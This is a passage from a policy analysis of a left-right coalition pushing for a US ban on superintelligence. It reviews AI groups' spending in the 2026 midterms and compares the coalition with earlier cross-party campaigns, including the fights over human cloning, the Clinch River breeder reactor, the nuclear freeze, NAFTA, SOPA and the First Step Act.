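The win records for Leading the Future and Public First come from NDTV Profit, which also gives higher spending totals than Gage, at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First (the group's own figure). Gage counts only independent spending for or against candidates that groups reported to the Federal Election Commission. The higher totals presumably include other costs. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the election, about six times Gage's total for all the AI groups.

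Success rates depend heavily on which races a group enters, and Leading the Future could raise its own by backing candidates who were sure to win. By Gage's count, it lost all three of the competitive general-election races it chose. Its most notable victory came in a New York Democratic primary in June, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

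The two largest AI networks spent mostly on primaries. By late October, they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The November results are therefore a poor test of how much the industry's money can influence elections.

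### Why eleven defeats prove little

The two groups that attacked candidates had a perfect record, but this doesn't prove that voters punished friends of the AI industry. The groups defeated ten different people, since both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, and nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats.

Suppose each of the nine Republicans had an 85% chance of losing without any AI advertisements. If the races were independent, the chance that all nine would lose would be 0.85⁹, or about 23%. At 95% each, it would be about 63%. The real chance is higher, because a national landslide pushes many races the same way. It would therefore not be surprising for all nine to lose even if the advertisements had no effect.

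The groups also chose their targets, and they had reason to pick politicians who already looked weak. To learn whether AI made a difference, a researcher would have to check whether these nine Republicans did worse than similar ones whom nobody attacked over AI.

The Democratic landslide doesn't explain the defeat of Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, who is a Democrat. Darline Graham lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state, after her opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and Leading the Future had spent millions supporting her. These two defeats are more informative than the others, but they are still weak evidence because both races involved local candidates and local disputes, and Graham's was about data centers rather than superintelligence.

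Public First backed candidates of both parties who favored stricter AI rules, but their results depended largely on party. Of the candidates Gage names, all four Democrats won, while four of the five Republicans lost in the landslide despite favoring AI rules. The exception was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

The Republican losses are bad news for the coalition. Several of the members who lost might have voted for AI safety bills. Those who survived tend to come from safer seats, where a primary challenger is a bigger threat than a Democrat, and primary voters are more likely to pay attention to Trump. However, seven Republicans joined the new House caucus on AI safety after the election, so some still see little risk in the subject.

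### The Republican quarrel after the defeat

Populists responded to the defeat by attacking the people around Trump. At a Reuters conference, Bannon blamed the war in Iran and the failure to carry out mass deportations or deal with H-1B visas, according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Reveals Messy Stephen Miller Prediction*. The article did not report AI as one of his reasons. Bannon expected the White House to return to "hardcore" policies now that Stephen Miller, the architect of many of Trump's immigration policies, had replaced Susie Wiles as chief of staff.

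Bannon broke with Trump over AI in September but could soon like the White House better for other reasons. Voters who return to Trump because of deportations would again be listening to a president who calls the danger of AI a hoax.

The Journal's *The MAGA biker brawl* (2026), an opinion column, describes Republicans fighting over foreign policy, immigration and who will succeed Trump, and doesn't mention AI as a dividing line. Tucker Carlson and Marjorie Taylor Greene broke with Trump over the Iran war, and Greene also broke with him over the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A populist revolt makes it easier for Republicans to disagree with Trump in general, but it helps the coalition only if some of the rebels take up AI as a cause.

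The column also questions whether Bannon still has many followers. It puts his podcast's regular audience at fewer than 25,000 and the weekly audience of Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist, at eight million. The figure for Bannon seems low, and the column gives no source for it. But if his influence is fading, his signature on the Statement will do less to keep Republican voters in the coalition.

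### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

When Sanders and Casar reintroduce their bill, a Republican cosponsor would be the clearest sign that the coalition is holding in Congress. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. A cosponsor from a strongly pro-Trump state would matter more than a retiring one, because voters who trusted that politician would have a cue to support the ban.

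The 2028 Republican primaries could produce an open argument about AI. The Journal lists Vance, Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley among the likely candidates for president. Vance opposes tighter controls, Cruz led the fight for preemption, and Hawley wants to stop data center construction. Voters couldn't use party labels to choose between them, and if one candidate gained support by attacking AI companies, others would soon copy him. Congressional primaries could show whether a Republican who supports a ban loses, as Inglis did.

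Pollsters could track the partisan gap by asking a separate question about a ban on superintelligence, in the same words each time, and publishing the results by party. If Trump's cue is influencing Republicans, Zaller's theory predicts that support for a ban will drop first among those who follow politics closely.

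## Earlier left-right coalitions against technologies

A ban can fail even when most voters in both parties want it. In May 2002, 90% of Americans opposed cloning to produce a baby and 61% opposed cloning embryos for medical research, according to Gallup's *Cloning Humans Turn Off Most Americans* (2002). Republicans, Democrats and independents hardly differed over research cloning. Abortion opponents and left-wing critics of biotechnology wanted Congress to ban both kinds. The House had already passed such a ban, and President Bush had said he would sign it. But the Senate never voted on the bill, and the United States still has no federal law against cloning a human being.

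Cross-party alliances also opposed a nuclear reactor and the nuclear arms race in the 1980s, and patents on genes and animals in 1995, but only the reactor's opponents got what they asked for.

### Human cloning

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. They had replaced the nucleus of a sheep's egg with one from an adult sheep's cell and put the resulting embryo into a surrogate mother. With a human egg, the same procedure could serve two purposes. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would implant the embryo to produce a baby. In research cloning, which its supporters called therapeutic, scientists would destroy the embryo to take its stem cells, from which they hoped to grow tissue that a patient's body wouldn't reject.

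Congress first tried to ban human cloning in 1998. Republican senators proposed a ban on both kinds of cloning, while the Democrats Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy proposed to ban only reproductive cloning. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003* reports that opponents filibustered the Republican bill. Its supporters got 42 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate, all from Republicans who opposed abortion. The biotechnology industry officially supported the Democratic bill but did nothing to pass it once the Republican one had failed.

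The industry probably preferred no law at all. The Center for Public Integrity's *Old Time Politics Block Legislation on Human Cloning* reports that the industry opposed human cloning but also opposed any legislation, on the grounds that the government already refused to fund such work.

The issue became urgent again around the start of 2001, when two teams said they would try to clone a person. On July 31 the House passed a ban on both kinds of cloning by 265 votes to 162, with support from 200 Republicans, 63 Democrats and two independents.

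The ban's supporters had different reasons. Many abortion opponents believe that an embryo is already a human life, so they objected to research cloning, which would create embryos in order to destroy them, at least as strongly as to cloned babies. Critics on the left worried more about business. In January 2002 Jeremy Rifkin, a longtime campaigner against biotechnology, circulated a statement that backed the total ban and attracted 68 signatures. The text, published by The Nation as *Statement in Support of Legislation to Prohibit Cloning*, warned that a market for human eggs would tempt women to risk hormone treatment and surgery, objected that companies had patented cloned embryos, and opposed a "commercial eugenics movement".

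In *Fusion Biopolitics*, published in The Nation, Rifkin argued that conservatives and the left both valued life for its own sake rather than for its usefulness. He conceded that conservatives applied this principle to the unborn, and the left to women, the poor, animals and the environment. He admitted that neither side was entirely comfortable with the alliance.

Bernie Sanders, then Vermont's only member of the House, was one of the two independents who voted for the ban. He also voted against a substitute that would have allowed research cloning, according to the roll calls in Human Life Action's *Human Cloning Ban*. The House passed a similar ban in February 2003, by 241 votes to 155. Sanders voted for this one too, as did Marsha Blackburn, a first-term Republican from Tennessee, according to Human Life Action's *Human Cloning Prohibition Act*. Both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in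 2026.

Sanders still faced criticism for those votes when he ran for president in 2016. KQED quoted the Nobel laureate Harold Varmus, who called the issue "a litmus test" that many thought Sanders had failed. His campaign replied that he strongly supported stem cell research, including research on embryos. A politician who votes for a broad ban may have to keep explaining that he isn't against medicine.

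### How the Senate deadlocked

Nearly every senator opposed cloning to produce babies, but they disagreed about cloning for research. Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, and Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat who supported abortion rights, sponsored the bill to ban both. Feinstein, Kennedy and the Republicans Arlen Specter and Orrin Hatch backed a ban on reproductive cloning that expressly allowed cloning for research.

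The Senate was roughly evenly divided, and about a dozen senators were undecided. In June 2002, negotiations over voting procedure broke down. Tom Daschle, the Democratic majority leader, wanted the Senate to vote on Brownback's bill first and the narrower one last. California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans ‘Appear Dead’ in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon* explains that Brownback refused because, if his bill failed, its supporters might vote for the narrower one to pass something.

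He had reason to worry. Suppose 48 senators preferred the total ban and 52 the narrower one, and either bill needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The total ban would fail. But if 8 of its supporters decided that a narrow ban was better than none, the narrow ban would pass. The other 40 would see that as a defeat, because the law would explicitly permit scientists to create embryos and destroy them, so they would do better to prevent both votes. The Senate could then pass no ban at all, even though all 100 senators opposed cloning babies.

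The narrower bill might not have become law anyway. Health secretary Tommy Thompson said he would recommend a veto, according to *U.S. Senate Braces for Historic Votes on Human Cloning* in the National Right to Life movement's NRL News.

Supporters of the total ban made both moral and practical arguments. They said that once laboratories were full of cloned embryos, nobody could stop a doctor somewhere from implanting one. Bush told the public that anything less than a total ban would be almost impossible to enforce. Safety advocates similarly argue that the law has to stop AI development before it reaches superintelligence, because by then it may be too late. That is a good reason for a broad ban, but such a ban also covers work that people value. Patients with diabetes or Parkinson's disease had a stake in research cloning, just as patients today have a stake in medical AI.

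A temporary halt to research was the most promising compromise. Bush's Council on Bioethics unanimously recommended a permanent ban on reproductive cloning. In June 2002, nine members voted to allow research cloning under regulation and eight did not. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning*, two of the nine switched to a four-year moratorium because they wanted more time for discussion, although they had no ethical objection to the research. The final count was 10 to 7 for the moratorium. People who thought research cloning was wrong and people who only thought it was premature could both accept the moratorium, much as people who never want superintelligence built and people who only want it delayed can both accept the Statement on Superintelligence.

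But the Senate never voted on that compromise. Brownback and Landrieu tested support for a moratorium in June, and senators on the other side considered stricter rules for research, but neither broke the deadlock. Brownback then tried to attach a ban on patenting cloned embryos to a terrorism insurance bill. The Senate voted 65 to 31 to limit debate, which also ruled out unrelated amendments, according to *Cloning*, a legislative record kept by the National Institutes of Health.

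The House's second vote, in 2003, did not change the outcome in the Senate. Members reintroduced bills in 2005, but neither chamber passed one in that Congress, according to NIH. The dispute had shifted to federal funding for stem cell research, which led to the first veto of Bush's presidency in July 2006. In 2007 scientists found a way to make similar stem cells from human skin, which made the argument much less urgent for both sides.

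The same disagreement blocked an international ban. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, but the United States and other countries insisted on a ban on all human cloning. In March 2005 the United Nations General Assembly settled for a nonbinding declaration, which urged governments to ban all forms of human cloning, according to WWRN's *Poll Finds Strong Opposition to Cloning for Any Purpose*.

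### What the public wanted

Polls looked more favorable to a cloning ban than they do to a ban on superintelligence. The cloning polls showed no partisan gap on research cloning and close to unanimous opposition to cloning babies.

The answers still depended on the question. In the same Gallup survey that found 61% against cloning embryos for research, 52% called medical research with stem cells from human embryos morally acceptable. Some of the 52% were probably thinking of spare embryos from fertility clinics. Jones and Carroll found in *Americans Oppose Idea of Human Cloning* that people tended to favor cloning human cells to treat disease as long as it didn't create new human beings. Senators on either side could therefore claim that the public agreed with them.

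Disapproval was also a poor predictor of support for a ban. In 1997, 88% of Americans said human cloning would be morally wrong, but only 58% favored an outright ban in a 1999 poll that Gallup cites. The polls were two years apart, so the 30-point gap is inexact, but it is large. People who fear superintelligence may be just as reluctant to ban it.

Abortion hurt the coalition against cloning more than party loyalty did. Half of the people who called themselves pro-choice favored cloning embryos for research, compared with 20% of those who called themselves pro-life. In Congress, many supporters of abortion rights hesitated to criticize research cloning because they feared that a law protecting embryos would help their opponents restrict abortion. This is less of a problem for the coalition against superintelligence. A union leader can vote with Johnnie Moore on AI without giving up anything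 on abortion, because a ban on superintelligence sets no precedent for abortion law.

### Signatures that didn't last

The left's support for the total ban began to weaken within weeks. For *Sins of Petition*, The American Prospect contacted signers of Rifkin's statement. The sociologist Stanley Aronowitz couldn't remember signing and blamed his crowded email inbox. Quentin Young, a former president of the American Public Health Association, had misread the text and then signed an opposing petition. The historian Howard Zinn asked the interviewer to explain the difference between stem cells and cloned embryos, then said he regretted signing because he "didn't really know the issues."

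The magazine supported research cloning and had an interest in embarrassing the signatories, but it quoted many of them by name. The list was also less left-wing than it sounded. Wesley J. Smith, a frequent contributor to the conservative Weekly Standard, welcomed the signatures of "68 leftist activists" in the Washington Examiner's *Strange Clonefellows*, although he was one of the 68 himself.

In March 2002, over 100 liberal leaders and experts signed a milder letter organized by the Center for Genetics and Society. It asked for a ban on cloned babies but only a moratorium on research cloning, according to the press release *As Vote Nears, 100 Liberal Leaders and Experts Tell U.S. Senate* (2002). Some signers withdrew from this letter too. The American Prospect complained that the moratorium had no specified end date, which made it hard to distinguish from Brownback's ban.

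Herbert Gans, a sociologist, withdrew because abortion opponents had used the letter for their own purposes and changed its political meaning. The National Right to Life Committee had run advertisements against two Democratic senators that boasted of support from environmental and women's health groups. Brownback made the same boast on television. Signatories who could tolerate agreeing with the right in writing were much less happy to help it defeat their political allies.

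Friends of the Earth, Greenpeace and the Boston Women's Health Collective joined the fight, but the Sierra Club, Planned Parenthood and the National Organization for Women, which had far more members, stayed out. Rifkin had brought in well-known individuals but not the organizations that could have pressured Democratic senators.

The coalition against superintelligence is stronger on both counts. The American Federation of Teachers helped write the Pro-Human AI Declaration and endorsed it as an organization. Sanders and Bannon have appeared at the same event, so neither will be surprised if the other uses his name. But nobody has yet used the agreement between Bannon and the teachers' union in advertisements against a Democrat.

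Although the federal ban failed, the allies got part of what they wanted. By April 2006, 13 states had banned reproductive cloning, and six of these had also banned research cloning. The Food and Drug Administration claimed that nobody could clone a person without its permission, though some legal scholars doubted it had that power. There has been no confirmed case of a cloned baby. Research cloning did go ahead, and in 2013 scientists in Oregon became the first to obtain stem cells from cloned human embryos. Almost no scientist wanted to clone a baby, but research cloning mattered to a large industry. Superintelligence is much more like research cloning in this respect, because several of the richest companies in the world want to build it.

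### The Clinch River breeder reactor

A breeder reactor turns ordinary uranium into plutonium, so it can produce more fuel than it uses. In the early 1970s, when experts expected uranium to run short, Congress approved a demonstration breeder beside the Clinch River in Tennessee. Private utilities contributed, but taxpayers would pay most of the cost.

Environmentalists opposed the Clinch River Breeder Reactor because plutonium is highly toxic and terrorists or foreign governments could use it to make bombs, as the League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1983) explains. Fiscal conservatives thought the project was a waste of money. President Carter had also tried to stop it. In a statement reproduced in The American Presidency Project's *Clinch River Breeder Reactor*, he called it "premature, technically outmoded, and unnecessary" and complained that it was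 costing $15 million a month.

Southern Exposure's *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Bagged* (1984) reports that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, worked alongside Ralph Nader's Congress Watch, the National Taxpayers Union alongside the Machinists Union, and the Council for a Competitive Economy alongside the Sierra Club. These allies could disagree about nuclear power and still oppose the reactor. Henry Sokolski, a conservative critic of the project, said he was trying to help the nuclear industry. According to the press article *Perils of Clinch River*, he thought the breeder had become such a burden on the industry that clever antinuclear activists would have kept the project going for a few more years.

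The same article reports a rumor that some conservatives mainly wanted to punish Howard Baker, the moderate Tennessee Republican who led the Senate. If so, they had another reason to vote no, one their allies didn't need to share.

The allies demanded only that Congress stop funding the breeder reactor, and they could repeat that demand every year. In May 1981 the House science committee voted 22 to 18 to end the funding, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel kills funds for US breeder reactor*, but Congress kept the project going. Nader, in *Tehnological Dinosaur*, credited Representative Claudine Schneider, a Rhode Island Republican, with leading the opponents in Congress. He pointed out that the government had spent $1 billion without breaking ground.

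In December 1982 the House voted 217 to 196 to cut off funding for the Clinch River breeder reactor. The Senate restored it by a single vote, 49 to 48, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1982). The two chambers then compromised, funding site preparation but not new construction. By October 1983 the project's support in the Senate had dropped from 49 votes to 40, and 56 senators voted to end it, even though Republicans controlled the chamber and the Reagan administration, Westinghouse and private utilities had lobbied for the reactor.

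The allies deserve some of the credit, but the project had also become much harder to defend. League of Conservation Voters (1982) noted that prospectors had found huge new deposits of uranium and that forecasters had cut projections of demand for nuclear plants by 90%. A breeder made little sense if ordinary fuel was cheap. AI investors believe the industry's product is becoming more valuable, so opponents of superintelligence can't expect market conditions to help them in the same way.

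The alliance lasted about three years and ended because it had won. Its members could easily form another. In 1995 environmentalists and fiscal conservatives joined forces against federal nuclear research, and Congress cut support for the research by more than a third (Los Angeles Times, 1995).

### The nuclear freeze

The campaign for a nuclear freeze was much larger than the other three. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, wrote a short appeal asking the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Both countries would keep the weapons they already had. Forsberg wanted a demand that people could understand without technical knowledge and that didn't require either side to disarm first.

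Churches, peace groups, doctors and several national unions took up the nuclear freeze. On June 12, 1982, around a million people demonstrated in New York. That fall, voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. Reagan had carried eight of those nine states in 1980. National polls usually found more than 70% in favor, although support dropped sharply when pollsters suggested that the Soviets might cheat or gain an advantage.

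Moderate Republicans supported the nuclear freeze, but the conservative movement did not. Senator Mark Hatfield of Oregon, an evangelical Republican, sponsored the Senate resolution with Kennedy. In May 1983 the House passed its own version 278 to 149, with 60 Republicans in favor. But Jerry Falwell, who led the Moral Majority, campaigned against the freeze. In March 1983 Reagan asked the National Association of Evangelicals to oppose it, in the speech where he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". He had also claimed that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the movement. The coalition against superintelligence has attracted people much further to the right, including Bannon and Glenn Beck.

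The House resolution was not binding, and an amendment provided that a freeze would lapse if arms reductions didn't follow within a set time. Three weeks later the House voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile. A member could support both by arguing that the United States needed new missiles until the Soviets agreed to stop. In October the Senate rejected the freeze by 58 votes to 40. Walter Mondale, the Democratic nominee in 1984, endorsed it and lost 49 states. Voters evidently liked the freeze but didn't choose a president because of it. The freeze campaign shrank after the election and merged with an older peace group in 1987.

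The nuclear freeze movement may still have influenced Reagan. He proposed talks on reducing long-range weapons in May 1982, as the movement was approaching its peak, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner argued in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) that public pressure pushed the administration toward arms control. Robert McFarlane, one of Reagan's national security advisers, told Wittner that the White House had seen the freeze as a threat to congressional support for its weapons program and possibly to Reagan's reelection.

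McFarlane's testimony is good evidence that the movement worried the White House, but weaker evidence that it produced the 1987 treaty. The treaty also depended on Gorbachev's willingness to make concessions and on Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. Reagan's supporters credit the military buildup that the freeze would have stopped for the treaty.

The freeze's allies in Congress did better in votes on spending. In 1985 Congress limited the MX to 50 missiles, half of what Reagan wanted. In 1992 Hatfield and two Democrats attached a nine-month halt in nuclear tests and strict limits on later tests to a spending bill. The first President Bush disliked the provision but signed the bill, and President Clinton extended the halt. Twelve years after Forsberg's appeal, the United States had met one of her three requests by stopping its nuclear tests.

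### The appeal against patents on genes and animals

Before the fight over cloning, Rifkin organized a different alliance with religious leaders. On May 18, 1995, nearly 200 of them announced that they opposed patents on human genes and genetically engineered animals. The signatories included Catholic and Methodist bishops, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist leaders, and Richard Land, the Southern Baptists' chief spokesman on public policy. They argued that humans and animals "are creations of God, not humans" and that nobody could therefore claim to have invented them. Rifkin himself objected mostly to corporate control of living things.

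The appeal got wide press coverage, but the signatories hadn't agreed on a bill, and Congress didn't pass a ban. Biotechnology companies replied that nobody would invest in new medicines without patents. Many believers didn't object to the research itself, which made it harder to insist on a rule that might slow it down.

Rifkin was also an awkward ally. *Cloning Politics Makes for Strange Bedfellows* (1998), from the conservative National Center for Public Policy Research, argued that his hostility to technology and capitalism would overshadow legitimate moral concerns. It cited the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters, who thought Rifkin treated nature itself as sacred, whereas in Jewish and Christian scripture God tells people to subdue the earth. Religious conservatives who sign statements about AI with secular environmentalists could face the same criticism.

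Parts of the demand became law much later. From 2004, Congress barred the patent office from spending money to issue patents covering a human organism, and it made the rule permanent in 2011. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that companies can't patent human genes merely by isolating them, because genes are products of nature. That reasoning is close to the religious leaders' claim but doesn't rely on theology. The American Civil Liberties Union had helped bring the case for doctors, scientists and patients, who argued that one company's patents were restricting tests for cancer risk. But patents on genetically engineered animals remain legal.

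### Public money and private research

| Campaign | Allies | Demand | Active for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinch River | Environmentalists, a union, fiscal conservatives | End federal funding | About 3 years | Congress ended the project in 1983 |
| Nuclear freeze | Churches, unions, peace groups, moderate Republicans | US–Soviet halt to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons | About 4 years | House resolution, but no freeze |
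| Gene and animal patents | Religious leaders of left and right, Jeremy Rifkin | No patents on human genes or on animals | Mainly one appeal | No ban from Congress at the time; partial success years later |
| Human cloning | Abortion opponents, left critics of biotechnology | Ban on cloning embryos for any purpose | About 2 years as an alliance | The House passed it twice, the Senate never voted |

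The allies did best when they asked Congress to stop spending money. Clinch River is the clearest example, and the cloning fight followed the same pattern. Every year since 1996, Congress has attached a rule to its health spending bill denying federal money to research that creates or destroys human embryos. The rule covers cloned embryos, so opponents of research cloning kept federal money out of it even while they failed to restrict private money. The halt in nuclear tests and the rule on patenting human organisms also began as conditions on spending.

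Part of the reason is procedural. Most federal spending needs new approval each year, so a project's opponents get repeated chances to stop it and need to win only once. A ban on private research needs a new act of Congress, as does the preemption of state laws, so the people who want either one have to get it passed. Spending bills also have to pass eventually, so a president may accept a condition he dislikes in one, as Bush did in 1992.

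Cutting off money also avoids many arguments about definitions. Everybody knew what the Clinch River reactor was, but a ban on private research has to describe exactly what scientists may not do. Legislators could name a specific laboratory procedure in the cloning bills, and the Senate still couldn't agree on how much of it to prohibit. A ban on superintelligence would be harder to write because nobody can point to a single procedure that produces it.

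Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and the campaigns differed in other ways. The Clinch River reactor had lost its economic purpose, and the freeze depended on a foreign government. But all four suggest that the coalition is making a kind of demand that is hard to win. Private investors pay for most of the work on superintelligence, so Congress has no single project to cancel.

Congress could use a spending bill to forbid federal agencies to fund or buy AI designed to improve itself without human involvement, and to rule out bailouts of AI companies, which the Declaration also opposes. National populists and progressives could both vote for that without settling their dispute about China. But a company with enough private money could carry on. Advanced Cell Technology, a small Massachusetts firm, announced in November 2001 that it had cloned human embryos, almost six years after Congress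 cut off federal funds for such work.

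## Earlier left-right coalitions against corporate power, and what research finds

Left and right have also worked together on trade agreements, online copyright, technology monopolies and prison sentences. Two of these four alliances won. The copyright alliance stopped a pair of bills in 2012, and the sentencing alliance passed a prison law in 2018. Political scientists have also compared mixed alliances with more uniform ones across thousands of bills and hundreds of federal regulations. They found that an alliance benefits from including many kinds of organizations, at least when an issue gets attention, but there is much less evidence that it benefits from including allies of both parties.

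### The fight over NAFTA

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) removed most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Unions expected factories to move to Mexico. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate who had helped stop the Clinch River reactor, feared it would weaken American safety and environmental laws. Pat Buchanan, a conservative commentator who had run against President Bush in the 1992 Republican primaries, thought the agreement surrendered national sovereignty.

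By August 1993, leaders of progressive groups were having dinner every few weeks with conservative Republicans, textile interests and opponents of immigration, the Texas Observer (1993) reported. The two sides never became one movement, though. The Nation's *November 17, 1993* reproduces an argument from the left that workers needed "an alternative to the Ross Perots and Pat Buchanans". Perot, a Texas billionaire, was NAFTA's best-known opponent.

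President Clinton and the Republican leaders in Congress wanted NAFTA. About a week before the House voted, Clinton was 30 votes short, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *NAFTA FINAL APPROVAL ASSURED IN WAKE OF HOUSE VOTE* (1993), and he closed the gap with concessions to individual members. The opponents had little to offer wavering members. Los Angeles Times' *House Passes NAFTA, 234-200* (1993) called the margin unexpectedly large, but 17 members could have defeated the agreement by switching sides. Most Democrats voted no, as did Bernie Sanders.

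The Democrats among them also had other issues to work on with the president. Within two days of the vote, Clinton had tried to repair relations by telephoning the head of the AFL-CIO and the two House Democrats who had led the opposition, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported.

NAFTA's critics eventually won over both parties. In 1998 the House refused, by 243 votes to 180, to give Clinton "fast track", a procedure under which Congress votes on trade agreements without amending them. In 2016 both major presidential candidates opposed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a planned agreement among 12 countries, and Trump withdrew from it in 2017. A revised agreement with Canada and Mexico replaced NAFTA in 2020, with the AFL-CIO's support.

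By then NAFTA had been in force for 26 years. Critics of a trade agreement can still renegotiate it after that long, although many of the closed factories won't reopen. But if safety advocates are right about superintelligence, winning the argument 26 years late would be useless.

### SOPA and PIPA

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate were meant to cut off foreign websites that distributed pirated films and music. Courts could have ordered search engines to drop such sites and payment companies to stop serving them. Both bills had Republican and Democratic sponsors and the support of the film industry, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the AFL-CIO.

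Civil liberties groups saw the Stop Online Piracy Act and the PROTECT IP Act as censorship, and Tea Party groups saw them as an expansion of government power. Google and other internet companies didn't want to police websites. On January 18, 2012, the English-language Wikipedia shut down for a day in protest, and about seven million people signed a petition on Google's home page. ProPublica counted 31 opponents in Congress before the protest and 101 a day later. By January 20 the leaders of both chambers had shelved the bills.

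The allies needed only to stop two bills and never had to agree on how to fight piracy. They also had help that the coalition against superintelligence lacks, because the operators of some of the world's most visited websites could ask their users to call Congress. Google, which supported them, is now one of the companies that the Statement on Superintelligence would restrain.

### The bill against self-preferencing

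Ten years later, senators of both parties backed the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would have barred the largest online platforms from unfairly favoring their own products. Amazon, for example, couldn't have ranked its own batteries above a competitor's just because they were its own. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, sponsored the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 16 to 6 in January 2022, with Josh Hawley and Ted Cruz among the five Republicans in favor.

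The sponsors agreed on the text, but their supporters disagreed about what it would do to online speech. Some conservatives hoped it would stop platforms from suppressing right-wing views. In June four Democratic senators asked for changes because they feared companies would face lawsuits for removing hate speech. Satisfying them could have lost Republican votes.

Technology companies spent tens of millions of dollars on advertisements against the bill. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, never brought it to a vote, and it died when that Congress ended. Two much smaller antitrust measures became law that December as part of a spending bill. One raised the fees companies pay to propose very large mergers, and the other helped state attorneys general keep antitrust cases in the courts they chose.

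### The First Step Act

Conservatives and progressives tried for years to get a law shortening federal prison sentences before Congress passed one. Fiscal conservatives wanted to save money, evangelicals believed in second chances, and libertarians distrusted the government's power to lock people up. Progressives objected most to the racial disparities. In 2015 Koch Industries, the American Civil Liberties Union and the left-leaning Center for American Progress all backed the Coalition for Public Safety. A Senate committee approved a sentencing bill by 15 votes to 5 that October, but Mitch McConnell, the Republican majority leader, never brought it to a vote of the full Senate.

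The allies succeeded after Trump endorsed a milder bill in November 2018. The First Step Act passed the Senate 87 to 12 on December 18 and the House 358 to 36 two days later. Among other changes, it cut a 20-year mandatory sentence for some repeat drug offenders to 15 years. It applies only to federal prisons, which then held about one in eight American prisoners.

The First Step Act is the best evidence that left-right coalitions can pass laws as well as block them. But it was easier to pass than a ban on superintelligence would be, for two reasons. First, legislators who disagree about a prison sentence can settle on a number in between. The pause in Sanders's bill also has a number to negotiate, the amount of computing that triggers it, but it's hard to ban superintelligence halfway. Second, the act restrained the government and took nothing from a powerful industry.

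Trump's endorsement didn't permanently settle Republican disagreement over the law. Ron DeSantis voted for the House's first version as a congressman, but promised to repeal the law when he ran for president in 2023.

### Nader's predictions

Ralph Nader's *Unstoppable* (2014) is the most optimistic account of these alliances. It argues that progressives, conservatives and libertarians could together end corporate control of the government, and it proposes 25 reforms, including breaking up the biggest banks and auditing the Pentagon every year. In *Nader Goes Around the Bend*, Reason magazine found it odd that a liberal hero would lavish praise on Pat Buchanan.

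Nader explained the theory in the Democracy Now! interview *Ralph Nader on TPP, GM Recall, Nuclear Power*. He thought corporations and their political allies kept left and right divided by encouraging them to fight over social issues. He expected that once people talked locally about what they had in common, the press would notice and politicians would follow. Four of his claims in the interview are specific enough to check.

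He said in April 2014 that the House had enough votes to block fast track for trade deals, but the House approved it in June 2015 by 218 votes to 208.

**The minimum wage.** He expected that 70% to 80% support in polls would help raise the federal minimum wage. It was still $7.25 an hour in October 2026, according to Common Dreams' *How to Landslide the Corporatist Candidates*. Direct votes have been more successful. In 2020, 61% of Florida voters supported a $15 minimum while Trump carried the state.

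In July 2013 the House rejected, 217 to 205, an attempt to stop the National Security Agency from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. In an interview quoted by National Review, Nader said that once left-right alliances "click together, they're unstoppable". Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

He pointed to prison bills that left and right had passed together in more than a dozen states. The First Step Act followed four years later.

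So he was right about surveillance and prisons, where the allies wanted to limit the government, and wrong about the minimum wage, where they wanted to limit employers. Trade fits this pattern less well, but business wanted fast track and got it. The biggest banks also haven't been broken up. The Pentagon has undergone a full audit every year since 2018 and failed at least the first seven.

Nader seems to have mistakenly assumed that getting voters to agree was the hard part. Kirkus Reviews noted that his own book contains many examples of lawmakers "stymied by partisanship or in the corporate pocket". Most voters have favored a higher minimum wage for decades, but employers' opposition has been enough to stop it in Congress. The coalition against superintelligence also wants to restrain companies, and to give the government new powers to do so, which some of its conservative members may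 find hard to accept.

### Baptists, bootleggers and shared beliefs

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used laws that close liquor stores on Sundays to explain why some regulations succeed. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for a day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law and the bootleggers give them money, without the two groups ever needing to meet.

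Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in a 2023 essay. He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and AI executives who want regulation to protect them from competition as the bootleggers. Like Bannon's cartel charge, his argument fits a licensing system better than a ban on superintelligence.

If Yandle is right, the ban will be harder to pass because the coalition has many Baptists, in his sense, but hardly any bootleggers. Few rich companies would profit directly if nobody built superintelligence. His theory would predict that Congress is more likely to pass something the leading companies would accept, such as approval before release, and to defend it with the coalition's arguments.

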